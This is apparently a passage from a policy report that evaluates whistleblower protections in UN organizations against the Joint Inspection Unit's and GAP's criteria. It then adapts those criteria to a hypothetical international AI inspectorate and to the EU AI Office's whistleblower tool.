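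| | Small organizations | Medium-sized organizations | Large organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average full marks | 12.1 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| Witnesses who reported misconduct | 41% | 39% | 50% |
| Supervisors trained to handle reports | 25% | 18% | 31% |
| Staff who trusted their supervisor to handle a report well | 58% | 60% | 68% |
| People satisfied with how their supervisor handled a misconduct report | 34% | 32% | 51% |

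Large organizations had the best policies and the most reporting. But they also had more money, more specialized staff and more attention from the media and member states, any of which could explain the difference. Medium-sized organizations had better policies than small ones and slightly less reporting. Three groups are too few to show whether better policies help.

A better test would compare non-staff in organizations whose policies protected them with those in organizations whose policies did not. The survey recorded employer and contract type, so the JIU had the data for this.

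The reporting rate alone is not enough to judge a whistleblower policy, because a policy could encourage people to report misconduct without protecting them from retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) found that 69 percent of US employees who observed misconduct reported it, the highest rate in its research. But 44 percent of those asked about retaliation said they had experienced it, up from 22 percent in 2013.

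The inspectors asked organizations to survey their staff every two years (Recommendation 11). If the questions stayed the same, an organization could compare answers from before and after a policy change. The organizations generally agreed with the recommendation, but some wanted to choose the timing themselves.

### What difference do supervisors make?

A supervisor's behaviour may matter more than the policy's wording, because most people report problems to their supervisor first. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Ethical Leadership Around the World* (2017) cites earlier research, in the United States and at multinational organizations, which found that the quality of employees' relationships with their supervisors strongly influenced whether they reported problems to management. Good relationships may be more common in workplaces that are better run in other ways, so a strong correlation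 would not prove that improving relationships increases reporting.

In the JIU's survey, trust in supervisors to handle misconduct reports was more common than satisfaction among people who had reported to one. In medium-sized organizations, 60 percent trusted their supervisor to handle a report promptly and effectively, but only 32 percent of those who had reported misconduct to a supervisor were satisfied. The gap was large in organizations of every size. It does not show that reporting reduced trust, because the first figure includes people who never reported anything.

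Only 28 percent of supervisors had received extra training in handling reports. Of those, 95 percent at least partly agreed that it had prepared them for misconduct reports, but their opinion doesn't show that the training worked. In the table, satisfaction with supervisors was highest where training was most common and lowest where it was rarest, which is slightly more encouraging. But training may not explain this pattern, because large organizations did better on almost everything and the survey did not link employees to their own supervisors.

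In Recommendation 10, the inspectors asked for compulsory training for all supervisors and managers by the end of 2019. The organizations only partly agreed. Some thought the deadline unrealistic because managers need time to learn skills such as handling conflict. Their objection was reasonable, because a short online course can teach supervisors where to send a report but probably not how to stay calm when the report is about a friend.

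### Staff who disagreed but had no misconduct to report

Suppose instead that the procurement officer argues in a meeting that buying all the agency's water pumps from one company would leave villages without spare parts. The plan breaks no rule, and the officer doesn't accuse the director of anything. The director is annoyed, gives the officer a poor appraisal and stops inviting the officer to meetings.

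Cronin and Afifi call this respectful dissent, the right to express disagreement with the organization's policy or position. A retaliation complaint would fail its prima facie review, because dissent is not a protected activity. The officer could accuse the director of abuse of authority instead, but without the reversed burden of proof that applies in retaliation cases. According to the inspectors, such accusations also tend to confirm the accuser's reputation as a troublemaker.

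In the personnel cases that began as disputes of this kind, people described harassment, blacklisting, investigations opened in bad faith and forced resignations. Most of these cases led to disclosures to member states or the media, and in half of them the person resigned and sued. Only half of the survey's respondents (56 percent of men and 44 percent of women) agreed, even partly, that they could respectfully disagree with a decision without fear of retaliation.

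As a remedy, the inspectors proposed giving people better places to voice disagreement. They praised the UN human rights office's "HardTalks", open forums where staff can raise concerns with management, and a UN-Habitat committee where managers and the staff union meet every three to six months. Such meetings may prevent some disputes, but they do not protect staff whose managers resent what they say there.

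The organizations said it was unclear whether protection should apply to concerns that do not amount to wrongdoing, and that the review had not followed through on its own finding. The UN Joint Inspection Unit answered that the finding was context for the recommendation on training managers.

The organizations had the better argument here, though extending protection would not be simple. Almost any employee with a poor appraisal has disagreed with a manager, and if every disagreement were protected, managers would have to justify most of their decisions with clear and convincing evidence. An organization could limit protection to written objections about a serious risk, such as danger to the public or a large financial loss. That would exclude a complaint about office seating but cover the officer's warning about spare parts if villages risked losing their water supply.

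## Did the organizations change after the reviews?

By 2021, UN organizations had revised or replaced at least 14 of the 23 policies that Cronin and Afifi rated in 2018. It is harder to tell how much of this the review caused, or whether the new rules protected people better.

### How a recommendation takes effect

After publishing a report, the JIU enters its recommendations in an online tracking system. Each organization then records whether its executive head or governing body has accepted each recommendation, rejected it, called it irrelevant or left it under consideration. For accepted recommendations, it also records whether the work is finished, in progress or not started (Joint Inspection Unit, 2017). Some organizations also report the status of recommendations to their governing bodies. UNDP (2020), for example, did so for its Executive Board, covering recommendations from 2017 and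 2018.

According to the Joint Inspection Unit's web page *JIU Recommendations*, an organization's governing body may verify the entries or ask the JIU for a follow-up report, but does not have to. Until 2026, member states had to request access to the entries, and the public could not see them.

The Joint Inspection Unit does not track its informal recommendations. The 2018 review made several of these, including one for a common procedure for appeals to the UN's Ethics Panel. The table shows the 11 formal recommendations. Numbers 1 and 4 went to governing bodies and the rest to executive heads.

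| No. | What the inspectors asked for | Deadline | The organizations' joint response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channels for complaints about executive heads and others with a conflict of interest | 2020 | Said they had such rules or were revising them |
| 2 | An outside appeal when a retaliation complaint fails its screening | 2020 | Partial support |
| 3 | Policy updates to close the gaps found in the ratings | 2020 | Partial agreement |
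| 4 | Clearly defined independence for the ethics, oversight and ombudsman posts | 2020 | General support |
| 5 | Guidance on what to report, how and to whom, in every working language | End of 2019 | General support, with worries about cost and the deadline |
| 6 | Procedures to protect people before retaliation happens | 2020 | Found it unclear and hard to support |
| 7 | Standard procedures and checklists for retaliation cases | 2020 | Mostly welcomed it, but many doubted the need |
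| 8 | Anonymous reporting channels | 2020 | Support |
| 9 | A public annual report on cases | End of 2019 | Support, with concerns about privacy |
| 10 | Compulsory training for supervisors and managers | End of 2019 | Partial support |
| 11 | A staff survey every two years | 2020 | General support |

### The organizations' comments and the JIU's reply

The organizations commented jointly through the Chief Executives Board in December 2018. On 25 January 2019, the JIU's executive secretary asked the board to correct or clarify nine passages. Joint Inspection Unit (2019) contains both documents. Apart from the ratings and the 17 personnel cases, the two sides mainly disagreed about whether the recommendations would work.

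Recommendation 6 had the worst reception. Most organizations doubted that a written procedure could prevent retaliation by itself, and some said new procedures would be "unnecessary and counterproductive" because their policies already let them protect people during the screening. The JIU answered that it had never meant the procedure to stand alone. The organizations were right that a written procedure alone does not stop a manager from retaliating. But a policy that allows early protection does not ensure that people receive it, and only three of the 17 people in the personnel cases had received interim protection.

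On Recommendation 7, the organizations asked how standard procedures would differ from the detailed policies they already had. They also complained that the inspectors had ignored costs, since all but the largest ethics offices had one to four staff, who also had other duties. The JIU pointed out that it had asked only for "realistic" time frames, which does not really answer the complaint about costs. Later evidence supports that complaint. Roscher found in 2021 that requests to ethics offices had in many cases more than doubled within a few years, while resources had not kept pace. Still, a checklist for investigators costs little and would probably save a small office some time.

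The organizations supported an annual report on cases but warned that nobody can completely remove information from the internet. Details of a case could expose the complainant and lead to legal claims. Some also objected to publishing open cases, or cases closed at the first stage. The JIU replied that it meant only completed cases, and pointed to UNICEF, which published statistics on disciplinary measures without mentioning the type of misconduct. That is safe for complainants but leaves out the allegations and findings that the JIU asked for in Recommendation 9.

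The JIU did not address the comments on Recommendations 1, 2 and 4, the three that would most limit executive heads and their staff, in its letter. It did not have to, because the letter was a request for corrections, but some of those comments deserved an answer.

The UN Secretariat raised a legal difficulty about complaints against the Secretary-General. The UN Charter does not expressly provide for investigating the Secretary-General, whom the General Assembly appoints on the Security Council's recommendation and whose immunity the Security Council has the authority to waive. The Secretariat added that the question had "not arisen in practice". A procedure would therefore need careful drafting, but it is still worth having, because it is much easier to agree on an investigator before there is an accusation.

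The organizations also thought the inspectors had overlooked the drawbacks of term limits, such as the difficulty of removing a poor performer during a long single term. That is a real problem, but it is not a reason to have no limit, since a poor performer in a permanent post can stay even longer.

The organizations' broadest criticism was that the review did not look deeply enough at root causes. Many blamed uneven application of the rules, within and between organizations, more than the wording of policies. They also wanted more attention to the legal remedies open to staff who had not received protection. The criticism about root causes is only partly fair. The inspectors devoted whole chapters to practice and culture, but in Recommendation 3 they asked organizations to fix the shortcomings identified in their ratings, which covered only written rules.

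### What the acceptance figures show

According to the Joint Inspection Unit's annual report for 2025, the organizations say they accepted 85.4 percent of the recommendations issued in 2018 and carried out 85.8 percent of the ones they accepted. That comes to 73.3 percent of all the 2018 recommendations, compared with 64 percent for those issued from 2017 to 2024. Older recommendations tend to have higher rates, partly because organizations have had more time to act.

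The 2018 figures combine all seven of that year's reports and notes. The whistleblower review contained 11 of the 52 recommendations, or 21 percent, and organizations had still not implemented 27 percent of the year's total. If every recommendation counted equally, the organizations could have ignored all 11 and still reached the published figure. That is very unlikely, but the annual figure does not rule it out. The JIU's new public dashboard breaks the results down by report and organization, so outsiders can now check what each organization says it has done about a single review.

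An organization's overall rate of accepting or carrying out recommendations also doesn't reliably show what it did about whistleblowing. The ITU had carried out 40.3 percent of the recommendations it accepted from 2017 to 2024, the lowest rate of all, and the IAEA had accepted 43.7 percent of those it received. But both had revised their whistleblower policies by 2021.

The ITU has been working through its outstanding recommendations since late 2025. In a 2026 document for its Council, it reports substantial progress in both implementation and "reporting accuracy". Out-of-date entries may therefore partly explain its low rate.

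A recommendation marked "implemented" may also have changed very little. Roscher found that only 63 percent of UN Secretariat staff had completed the compulsory ethics course in 2019, up from less than half in 2017. In peacekeeping missions, 50 percent of civilian staff had completed it, and most senior mission leaders had not finished their required training. UNICEF had reached 93 percent of its staff by January 2021. This was a general ethics course, not the training for managers in Recommendation 10. But an organization could make that training compulsory and mark the recommendation as implemented even if many managers had never taken it.

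### Which policies changed, and why

Roscher counted nine organizations among the UN and its funds and programmes. By 2021, all except the Secretariat had changed their whistleblower policies since the review. The specialized agencies were slower. The FAO, ICAO, the ILO, the ITU and UNESCO had introduced new policies, but UNIDO, the World Tourism Organization and the World Meteorological Organization were still revising theirs. The IAEA revised its policy in 2020.

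Roscher credited the 2018 ratings and recommendations with prompting many of these revisions. As a JIU inspector, Roscher was not a neutral judge of the JIU's influence. However, several organizations had reported in the joint comments that the review's findings had informed their updates.

The dates make the JIU's influence harder to measure. UNDP, UNICEF, UNOPS and the World Food Programme told the inspectors that they had updated their policies in 2018, before the review was final. They had seen their draft ratings in November 2017, so the review may still have influenced them, but some of the work could have begun earlier. Other improvements came too early to result from the ratings. WIPO introduced its outside appeal in 2017, and the Secretary-General issued a revised policy in January of that year, four months before the review began.

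The Secretariat's January 2017 revision also changed the deadline for screening retaliation complaints, but the change was less helpful than it looked. The ethics office previously had 45 days from receiving a complaint. The new policy gave it 30 days from receiving all the information it had requested. Peter Gallo, a former UN investigator, objected that the office could now take as long as it wished. Schaefer (2017), in *The U.S. Should Enforce the Law to Improve U.N. Whistle-blower Protections*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes this criticism with approval. His objection probably goes too far, since an office cannot easily keep asking for documents forever. But if the last document arrives six weeks after the complaint, the new deadline falls almost four weeks later than the old one.

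The next table compares the rules at three organizations on an indicator that each had failed in the JIU's ratings.

| Organization | Indicator | End of 2017 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Confidential and anonymous reporting | Refused anonymous reports and did not guarantee confidentiality | Accepts anonymous reports, including through an outside hotline (2025) |
| IMO | Complaints about leaders | No specific provision | The JIU or another UN body's investigators handle complaints about the executive head, and the Council decides (2020) |
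| UN Secretariat | Informal advice | Mentioned the ombudsman only for people whose complaints had failed the screening | Same policy still in force |

The ITU made the clearest improvement, but its order on anonymous reports came seven years after the review, so other pressures may have mattered as much as the review did. The IMO might still get only a partial mark, because the indicator also requires rules on complaints about the head of oversight.

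The Secretariat's case is odd because its policy requires a review every year, and the JIU had marked that policy "not addressed" on informal advice and record-keeping. An annual review can reasonably end with no changes, but a few sentences would fix both of these gaps.

Nobody appears to have rated the new policies against the 22 indicators. Roscher used eight other standards for how ethics offices handle retaliation complaints, such as keeping them confidential and telling complainants the outcome in writing. Every organization met seven of them, but none met the eighth, which required the ethics office to inform the executive head of frivolous or intentionally false complaints. Roscher dropped that standard as obsolete. These results show that ethics offices had the basic procedures, but they don't show that organizations had closed the gaps in their policies.

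*Whistleblower protection at the United Nations* (Maslen 2021), a literature review for Transparency International, still called protection patchy and often inadequate. But it relied heavily on the JIU's 2018 findings and on older cases, so it is weak evidence about policies the organizations had adopted since then.

Progress on Recommendation 2 is easier to judge. The inspectors had wanted every organization to have options for a second review of refused complaints by 2020. In 2019 the heads of UN ethics offices formed a group to make their work more consistent, which Roscher attributes to the 2018 review. In 2021 they were still discussing who should do the second review in organizations outside the Ethics Panel. Pairs of organizations could sign agreements, or all of them could share one system, but a common system was difficult because some ethics offices were much less independent than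 others. Some organizations had meanwhile hired an outside expert to do the second review.

### Withholding money

The United States tried to enforce similar demands through its funding. Its annual spending laws required it to withhold 15 percent of its contribution to a UN organization unless the Secretary of State reported to Congress that the organization was enforcing best practices for protecting whistleblowers, including access to external arbitration. Maslen traces the penalty to a 2014 law, and Schaefer traces it to legislation enacted in 2015. Congress included similar language for 2016 and 2017.

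As of April 2017, the United States had used the provision only once, against WIPO. John Kerry, then Secretary of State, had reported that every other UN organization met the standard. Schaefer argued that this could not be right, because no UN organization offered external arbitration. Miranda Brown, a former UN human rights official who said she had suffered retaliation, had asked for such arbitration. The Secretary-General's office replied that the UN's justice system gave the Secretary-General no legal basis to agree.

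This reply supports Schaefer's reading of the law, but it also shows a problem with the penalty. Withholding money from the Secretariat would have punished it for a justice system that the General Assembly had established and the Secretary-General could not change alone. Only the member states could have introduced arbitration, and the United States had one vote among them.

Schaefer also cited GAP's finding that the UN Ethics Office granted only 3 percent of applications for protection between 2006 and 2014. That should have led the State Department to look closely before approving the Secretariat's policy, although the rate does not show how many applicants deserved protection.

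WIPO is the best evidence that financial pressure can lead to reform. It introduced a new policy with an outside appeal in 2017, and then received the most full marks in the JIU's ratings. But the dispute over its director-general, Francis Gurry, had already led other member states to demand reforms. WIPO earns most of its income from patent and trademark fees, so the money it lost was probably a small part of its budget, and the embarrassment of being the only organization to fail may have mattered more.

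The threat may have had an effect without being used. Schaefer suggested that António Guterres, the new Secretary-General, may have revised the Secretariat's policy in January 2017 because he feared the incoming Trump administration would apply the law more strictly. There is no direct evidence of this, and Cronin and Afifi instead trace the revision to the Dispute Tribunal's 2012 ruling in the *Wasserstrom* case.

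The development banks faced a weaker threat, because the 2005 US law only set out what the Treasury should promote. The law's conditions concern the banks, although Maslen describes it as requiring the UN to adopt whistleblower policies. GAP also thought the Treasury was too lenient, because it gave banks credit for promised policies. A promise can be a fair sign of progress in an interim report, but it doesn't protect someone who loses a job before the policy takes effect.

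The 15 percent provision has always needed annual renewal, and Schaefer urged Congress to make it permanent. Maslen still described the penalty in December 2021. Whether it applies in 2026 depends on the current spending law, not the older ones.

### What benchmarks could not change

Organizations were quicker to rewrite their policies than to limit the power of their executive heads. The JIU recommended term limits for heads of ethics offices in 2010 and stressed them again in 2018. In 2021, Roscher found that ten organizations still had neither a term limit nor any restriction on what the head of ethics could do after leaving. Roscher also found that five organizations set a term but divided it into several shorter contracts. A head of ethics on a one-year contract has good reason to worry about upsetting the executive head, even if the official term is five years.

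Many organizations had also not introduced the staff surveys on integrity that the JIU had recommended in 2010, but UNDP included nearly two dozen ethics questions in each of its staff surveys.

Member states do not always want stronger oversight either. From 2006 to 2008, a UN task force on procurement fraud issued 20 reports of serious corruption, including findings against a senior staff member from Singapore and two from Russia. According to Schaefer, Singapore then led a successful campaign to end the task force's funding and mandate. The UN's regular investigators took over its unfinished cases and closed most of them without action. Schaefer is a strong critic of the UN and does not give Singapore's side. But if the account is right, leaving enforcement to governing bodies will not work when the findings embarrass their own members.

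The JIU told each organization which tests it had failed but could not penalize it. The United States could impose a penalty, but Schaefer thought it needed to tell organizations much more clearly what to fix. A funder or governing body could both identify failures and penalize them by tying part of an organization's funding to published marks. Organizations would then have more reason to improve, but also more reason to dispute every mark and to fix only their written rules. To limit this, the funder would also have to test what organizations do in practice.

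## Which criteria could be used to judge an AI inspectorate's channel?

An AI inspectorate would have to handle two kinds of reports. Its own staff might report fraud or misconduct inside the inspectorate, and the JIU and GAP wrote their criteria for such cases. Engineers at AI companies or state laboratories might also report that their employer was breaking the AI agreement. The inspectorate would not employ these engineers, so if they were dismissed, it could not reinstate them or discipline the managers responsible.

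### Proposals for whistleblowing under AI agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 methods that states could use to check compliance with an AI agreement. It combines them into six layers, so that a violator who defeats one layer still has to get past the others. Some layers rely on hardware, such as sensors on AI chips, and another consists of whistleblower programs.

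The paper covers large-scale AI work, which it defines as using thousands of high-end chips over several months. Whistleblowing suits that scale because such a project needs many employees, any of whom could report it. The paper expects methods that rely on personnel to be unreliable for small-scale use of a powerful model, which may involve only a few people. It expects whistleblowers to be good at revealing practices that affect most employees' daily work, such as cybersecurity rules. A change that only three engineers know about would be easier to hide.

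*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes protecting whistleblowers through measures such as guaranteed asylum, and giving them channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It rates such programs as highly feasible within a year. That timeline may be realistic for the channels but seems optimistic for the guarantees. A state that takes in another state's AI engineers has to be ready for a diplomatic dispute. The UN system has taken years over much smaller steps, such as arranging outside reviews of rejected retaliation complaints.

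*Verifying International Agreements on AI* leaves open which organizations should do the checking. Anyone who set up an inspectorate would still need a way to judge its reporting channel, and the JIU's and GAP's criteria are an obvious place to start.

Suppose an AI company tells the inspectorate that it is training a model on 5,000 chips. An engineer discovers that the company is also using a second, undeclared cluster for the same model, and reports it. Two weeks later the company dismisses the engineer. The executive head of a UN agency could reverse such a dismissal, but the inspectorate could only ask the company or its government to do so. The African Development Bank had the same problem with the project employee who reported fraud, because he did not work for the bank.

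### How the IAEA's policy compares

Of the organizations the JIU rated, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the work most like an AI inspectorate's. It checks whether states are keeping their nuclear commitments and reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* used an IAEA framework as the starting point for its own.

Cronin and Afifi gave the IAEA's policy full marks on 13 of the 22 indicators, one fewer than the median. They gave it partial marks on four and "not addressed" on five. The IAEA issued a new *Whistle-blower Policy* in April 2021, and the table compares its text with the nine indicators on which the old policy fell short. The last column is an estimate, because the JIU has not rated the new version.

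| Indicator | JIU's mark for 2017 | The 2021 policy | Full marks now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 Complaints about leaders | Not addressed | No rule on complaints about the director general | No |
| 2.3 Feedback | Partly | Required for retaliation complaints, but optional for misconduct reports | No |
| 3.2 Informal advice | Not addressed | Names mediation, the staff counsellor and the staff council | Yes |
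| 3.3 Outside appeal | Not addressed | Nobody can appeal the result of the first screening | No |
| 4.3 Time frames | Partly | Targets for most steps, but none for misconduct investigations | No |
| 4.4 Outside investigation | Partly | The oversight director may act to protect independence, but the policy names no outside investigator | No |
| 5.3 Single public document | Not addressed | Covers misconduct and retaliation together, and is public | Probably |
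| 5.4 Clear language, examples and translations | Partly | No examples | No |
| 5.5 Periodic review | Not addressed | At least every two years | Yes |

The new policy would therefore get full marks on 15 or 16 criteria. It is a real improvement, but it lacks the two safeguards that most limit the organization's leaders: a route for complaints about the director general and an outside appeal.

The policy has no rule about who would handle a complaint against the director general. Another IAEA rule may cover this, but someone who relied on the policy would not know about it. Reports go to the director of the oversight office. Under the IAEA's *OIOS Charter* (2014), the oversight director can open investigations independently but reports to the director general, who approves the office's annual work plan. Roscher found in 2020 that the IAEA had to consult its Board of Governors before appointing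 an oversight director but not before removing one. The oversight director also reports to a committee of the Board, as in the IAEA's *2022 Internal Audit, Management Services and Investigations Report* (2023). This gives the Board some information about investigations, but a complaint about the director general would still go first to a subordinate of the director general.

The deadlines are also long. The ethics chief has 30 days to screen a retaliation complaint after receiving all the information requested, investigators have 120 working days, and the director general then has 30 days to decide. These add up to about seven and a half months, not counting the ethics chief's review of the investigators' report, which has no deadline. The policy partly makes up for this by letting the oversight director or the ethics chief recommend interim protection at any point before the final report,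 so a complainant does not have to wait for the screening.

On the burden of proof, the IAEA's policy is stricter than the Inter-American Development Bank's 2012 rule but weaker than GAP's standard. A complaint passes the screening if the report was a "contributing factor" in the harm, which is GAP's wording. The IAEA can then win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, either that it would have done the same thing anyway or that its purpose was not to punish, intimidate or injure the person. The second defence could protect a manager who transferred a whistleblower just to calm the office down.

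Cronin and Afifi praised the IAEA's earlier policy for explaining how outsiders could report, and urged every organization to do the same. The 2021 policy still accepts reports from outsiders, who can stay anonymous, but only about misconduct involving the IAEA's own programmes and activities. A supplier could use it to report a bribe, but it has no procedure for a technician who knows that a government is hiding an enrichment plant. An AI inspectorate that copied the policy would therefore have no rules for the reports it most needed.

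Outsiders also get less protection. IAEA employees who retaliate against a contractor's staff may face discipline, but only the IAEA's own personnel can take a retaliation complaint to the ethics chief. The policy would offer the technician no remedy if their employer dismissed them.

### Sorting the criteria

The next table sorts the JIU's and GAP's criteria by how well they would fit an AI inspectorate, and adds four that neither organization developed for reports of this kind. The sorting is an untested argument about what such an inspectorate would need, and neither organization proposed it.

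| Fit | Criterion | Pass-or-fail question |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it stands | Several channels | Can people choose between at least two separate offices? |
| Usable as it stands | Anonymous follow-up | Can investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages? |
| Usable as it stands | Deadlines | Does a published rule limit the time for both the first review and the investigation? |
| Usable as it stands | Register | Does a written rule require a record of every report, including those the inspectorate rejects? |
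| Usable as it stands | Complaints about leaders | Does a complaint about the inspectorate's head go to someone who does not work for that person? |
| Usable if changed | Gag orders | Does national law cancel any contract term that forbids reporting to the inspectorate? |
| Usable if changed | Burden of proof | Must the outside employer prove that it would have acted the same way without the report? |
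| Usable if changed | Interim protection | Can someone with power over the outside employer suspend a dismissal during the case? |
| Usable if changed | Remedies | Will a person who wins receive compensation even if the employer refuses to pay? |
| Missing | Secret information | May people give the inspectorate classified or proprietary information without breaking the law? |
| Missing | Technical safety disagreements | Are people protected if they warn of a serious danger that breaks no rule? |
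| Missing | Technical traces | Must the inspectorate check whether evidence could identify its source before showing it to anyone else? |
| Missing | Hostile states | Has at least one other state agreed in advance to admit the person and their close family? |

### What the inspectorate could do by itself

By writing good rules and following them, an inspectorate could meet the five criteria that need no changes. It would not need a company's permission to keep a register or answer an anonymous message.

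A treaty might meet the JIU's test of having several channels by letting engineers report either to their national AI regulator or to the inspectorate. But the national regulator is no help to an engineer whose government is running the secret project they want to report, so at least one channel has to bypass the government.

Being able to ask anonymous reporters follow-up questions would matter even more than it does in a fraud case. A tip that a company has undeclared chips is hard to act on unless investigators can ask where the chips are, when the company began using them and how the sender knows. WHO's hotline already allows anonymous follow-up.

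The UN's usual deadlines are too long for an AI inspectorate. The IAEA allows nine weeks just for the first review of a misconduct report. Training a leading AI model typically takes several months. If the engineer in the example reported the undeclared cluster in the first week, the company could finish the model before the inspectorate finished its investigation. An inspectorate would probably need to assess urgent reports within days, and it would need enough technical staff on call to do so.

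A register naming people who have informed on a state's AI program would be a valuable target for that state's intelligence service, a risk the JIU did not have to consider. The inspectorate could record the date, subject and outcome of each report in the main register and store names separately, or not collect them at all. An outside reviewer could then check the register without learning who made each report.

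Some UN agencies now have better models for handling complaints about the inspectorate's head than those Roscher described in 2020. According to FAO's *Information Note* (2025), complaints about the heads of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the World Meteorological Organization go directly to the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services. That office screens them, decides whether to investigate and carries out any investigation, so nobody who works for the accused is involved. WHO's procedure is weaker because its own oversight office makes the first assessment, but that office must immediately tell an independent committee about the complaint.

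Other agencies had made less progress. In September 2025, nearly four years after Roscher's deadline, FAO had only a draft procedure and the International Labour Organization was still working on one. A new inspectorate could avoid such delays by adopting its procedure before it appoints its first head.

At the civil aviation agency, a council of member states decides what to do with the investigators' findings. This final decision could be difficult at an AI inspectorate, because its governing body would include states that it inspects. If someone accused the inspectorate's head of ignoring evidence against one of those states, that state should not vote on the case.

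### What would need the states' help

The criteria on remedies, the burden of proof and interim protection assume that the organization judging the complaint is also the employer, or at least has power over the employer. The engineer's employer is a company in a member state, so only that state's courts, or an arbitrator whose decisions bind the company, could apply these rules.

The AI agreement could require every member state to put the rules into national law. A reviewer could easily check whether a state had done this, but the law would offer little protection where courts do not rule against the government. Staff at a state laboratory would face the same problem, because the state would be both their employer and their judge. The outside arbitration that GAP recommends would be a stronger safeguard, but governments would have to accept it before a dispute arose.

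The ban on gag orders in Devine's checklist needs a similar change. An inspectorate could easily give up its own gag orders, but the engineer's contract is with the company. Unless national law cancels any gag terms in that contract, the company could sue the engineer for reporting.

Devine's checklist goes a little further than the JIU's on remedies because it covers people outside an ordinary employment relationship, who may need relocation, a protected identity or an end to a lawsuit against them. For the engineer, ending such a lawsuit could matter more than reinstatement, since a company could seek damages far larger than the engineer's salary.

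Compensation would be the easiest protection to provide without the employer's cooperation. Member states could pay into a fund when they joined, and the inspectorate could use it to cover lost pay and legal costs. However, a large payment might encourage false reports and would let the accused state say that the inspectorate had bought its evidence. The IAEA forbids its personnel to accept any payment for reporting outside the agency. Limiting the fund to documented losses would reduce the problem, but it would not satisfy a government determined to discredit the witness.

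A channel might fail these criteria because of the member states rather than the inspectorate, so a reviewer should grade the inspectorate and each state separately. Otherwise a well-run channel could get a poor grade because of one country's employment law, and that country would have little reason to change the law.

### What the existing criteria leave out

None of the JIU's 22 indicators deals with state or company secrets. GAP's checklist partly addresses them. In it, Devine would let organizations exclude from protection public disclosures of information covered by a statute or a binding confidentiality agreement, as long as people could still take that information to the organization's leaders or to designated law enforcement or legislative offices. An AI agreement could name the inspectorate as another permitted recipient.

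Companies would have good reason to worry about this, because the files that prove a violation might include a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who stole those could run the model. The inspectorate could ask people to describe where the evidence is instead of sending it, then use its own powers to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests using AI systems to examine sensitive data and report only a non-sensitive conclusion. It estimates that these systems would take one to four years to develop. Both sides would have to trust the system, but no inspector would need to read the files.

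One criterion is whether the channel covers technical safety disagreements. If the company has run every test that the agreement requires, but the engineer thinks the tests are too weak to detect a dangerous ability, no rule has been broken. Under most UN policies, the engineer's objection would count as dissent and would not be protected. The WHO and UNAIDS policies that the JIU rated expressly excluded disagreements over policy or management decisions, and the inspectors called that list of exclusions a useful practice.

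This exclusion is reasonable for arguments about a health agency's budget but could be harmful in AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that existing tests of AI risks are limited and that writing good rules is an unsolved problem. An engineer may well notice a danger before the rules cover it. GAP's checklist protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nothing illegal has happened. An inspectorate could adopt that test and require a written explanation of the technical reasons. It would have to protect the engineer from retaliation even if it disagreed with the warning.

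*Identification from technical traces.* An anonymous channel hides a name, but an AI company can often tell from its own computer records who had access to a document. If only four people opened a file on the undeclared cluster, and inspectors later ask about that file, the company has four suspects. Encrypting the engineer's messages to the inspectorate does not prevent this, because the evidence is in the company's system.

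The inspectorate could reduce the risk by hiding the reason for its visit. Arms control often relies on random sampling, and an inspectorate that regularly made random visits could add the suspect site to its next round. The company would then find it harder to tell whether anyone had reported it. This works only if inspectors find the evidence for themselves and never mention the report. The inspectorate might also have to wait for a plausible date while the training continued.

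An engineer who reports from a state that jails people for revealing its AI program needs a way out of the country more than an employment remedy. The inspectorate has no territory, so it would depend on other states to grant asylum. Those states would need to grant it to close family too, since the government could otherwise threaten relatives who stayed behind.

An offer of asylum might attract people who want to emigrate and have nothing to report. The inspectorate could check their claims against technical evidence, but a person in danger might not be able to wait. It would probably have to ask states to admit some people before it knew whether their claims were true.

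Interviews might be safer in some cases. The paper that proposes asylum guarantees also proposes that international inspectors interview people who work on AI development, in a neutral setting and with guarantees of their safety. If inspectors interviewed many employees at each site, someone who revealed a violation would stand out less than someone who contacted the inspectorate on their own. A state could still limit which employees were available, so the inspectors would need to choose whom to interview.

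### Testing the questions on the EU's whistleblower tool

No AI inspectorate exists yet, but the European Union has a channel with some of the same problems. The European Commission's AI Office enforces rules on companies that it does not own or employ. At the end of November 2025, the office launched an online whistleblower tool for reporting violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who can use it.

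The next table applies the questions to the tool. "Unclear" means that the Commission's public descriptions do not give a clear answer. The answer may be in EU law or in the office's unpublished procedures.

| Criterion | The AI Office's arrangements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several channels | A whistleblower tool and a complaints tool, both leading to the AI Office | Unclear |
| Anonymous follow-up | A secure inbox for questions and updates | Pass |
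| Deadlines | Updates on progress, but no stated time limits | Unclear |
| Register | Documented internal procedures, with no mention of a register | Unclear |
| Complaints about leaders | No stated route for complaints about the office itself | Unclear |
| Gag orders | No legal protection at launch; protection due from 2 August 2026 | Failed at launch |
| Burden of proof, interim protection and remedies | Depend on EU whistleblower law and how each country applies it | Unclear |
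| Secret information | Encryption and confidentiality procedures, but no stated rule on trade secrets | Unclear |
| Technical safety disagreements | Accepts reports of violations of the AI Act | Fail |
| Technical traces | Encryption, but no stated rule on checking evidence for clues to its source | Unclear |
| Hostile states | No offer of refuge | Fail |

The strongest feature of the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is its inbox for anonymous follow-up, which would be worth copying. According to the Commission, people can send documents in any EU language, answer the AI Office's questions without giving their names, and track their report's progress.

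An inspectorate should try to have legal protection for its users in place before it opens its channel. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* recounts that the Commission warned users at launch that the law did not protect them if their employer retaliated because a report broke a nondisclosure agreement. Reports were due to come under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which protects people from retaliation, only from 2 August 2026. For the first eight months, the office was asking people to take a risk from which it could not protect them, although its warning was honest and may have saved some users from a harmful mistake.

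The channel fails on technical safety disagreements partly because the office enforces a particular law and may not be able to act on a warning about a danger outside it. An engineer with such a warning would still need somewhere to take it, and might reasonably hesitate to use a form for reporting violations.

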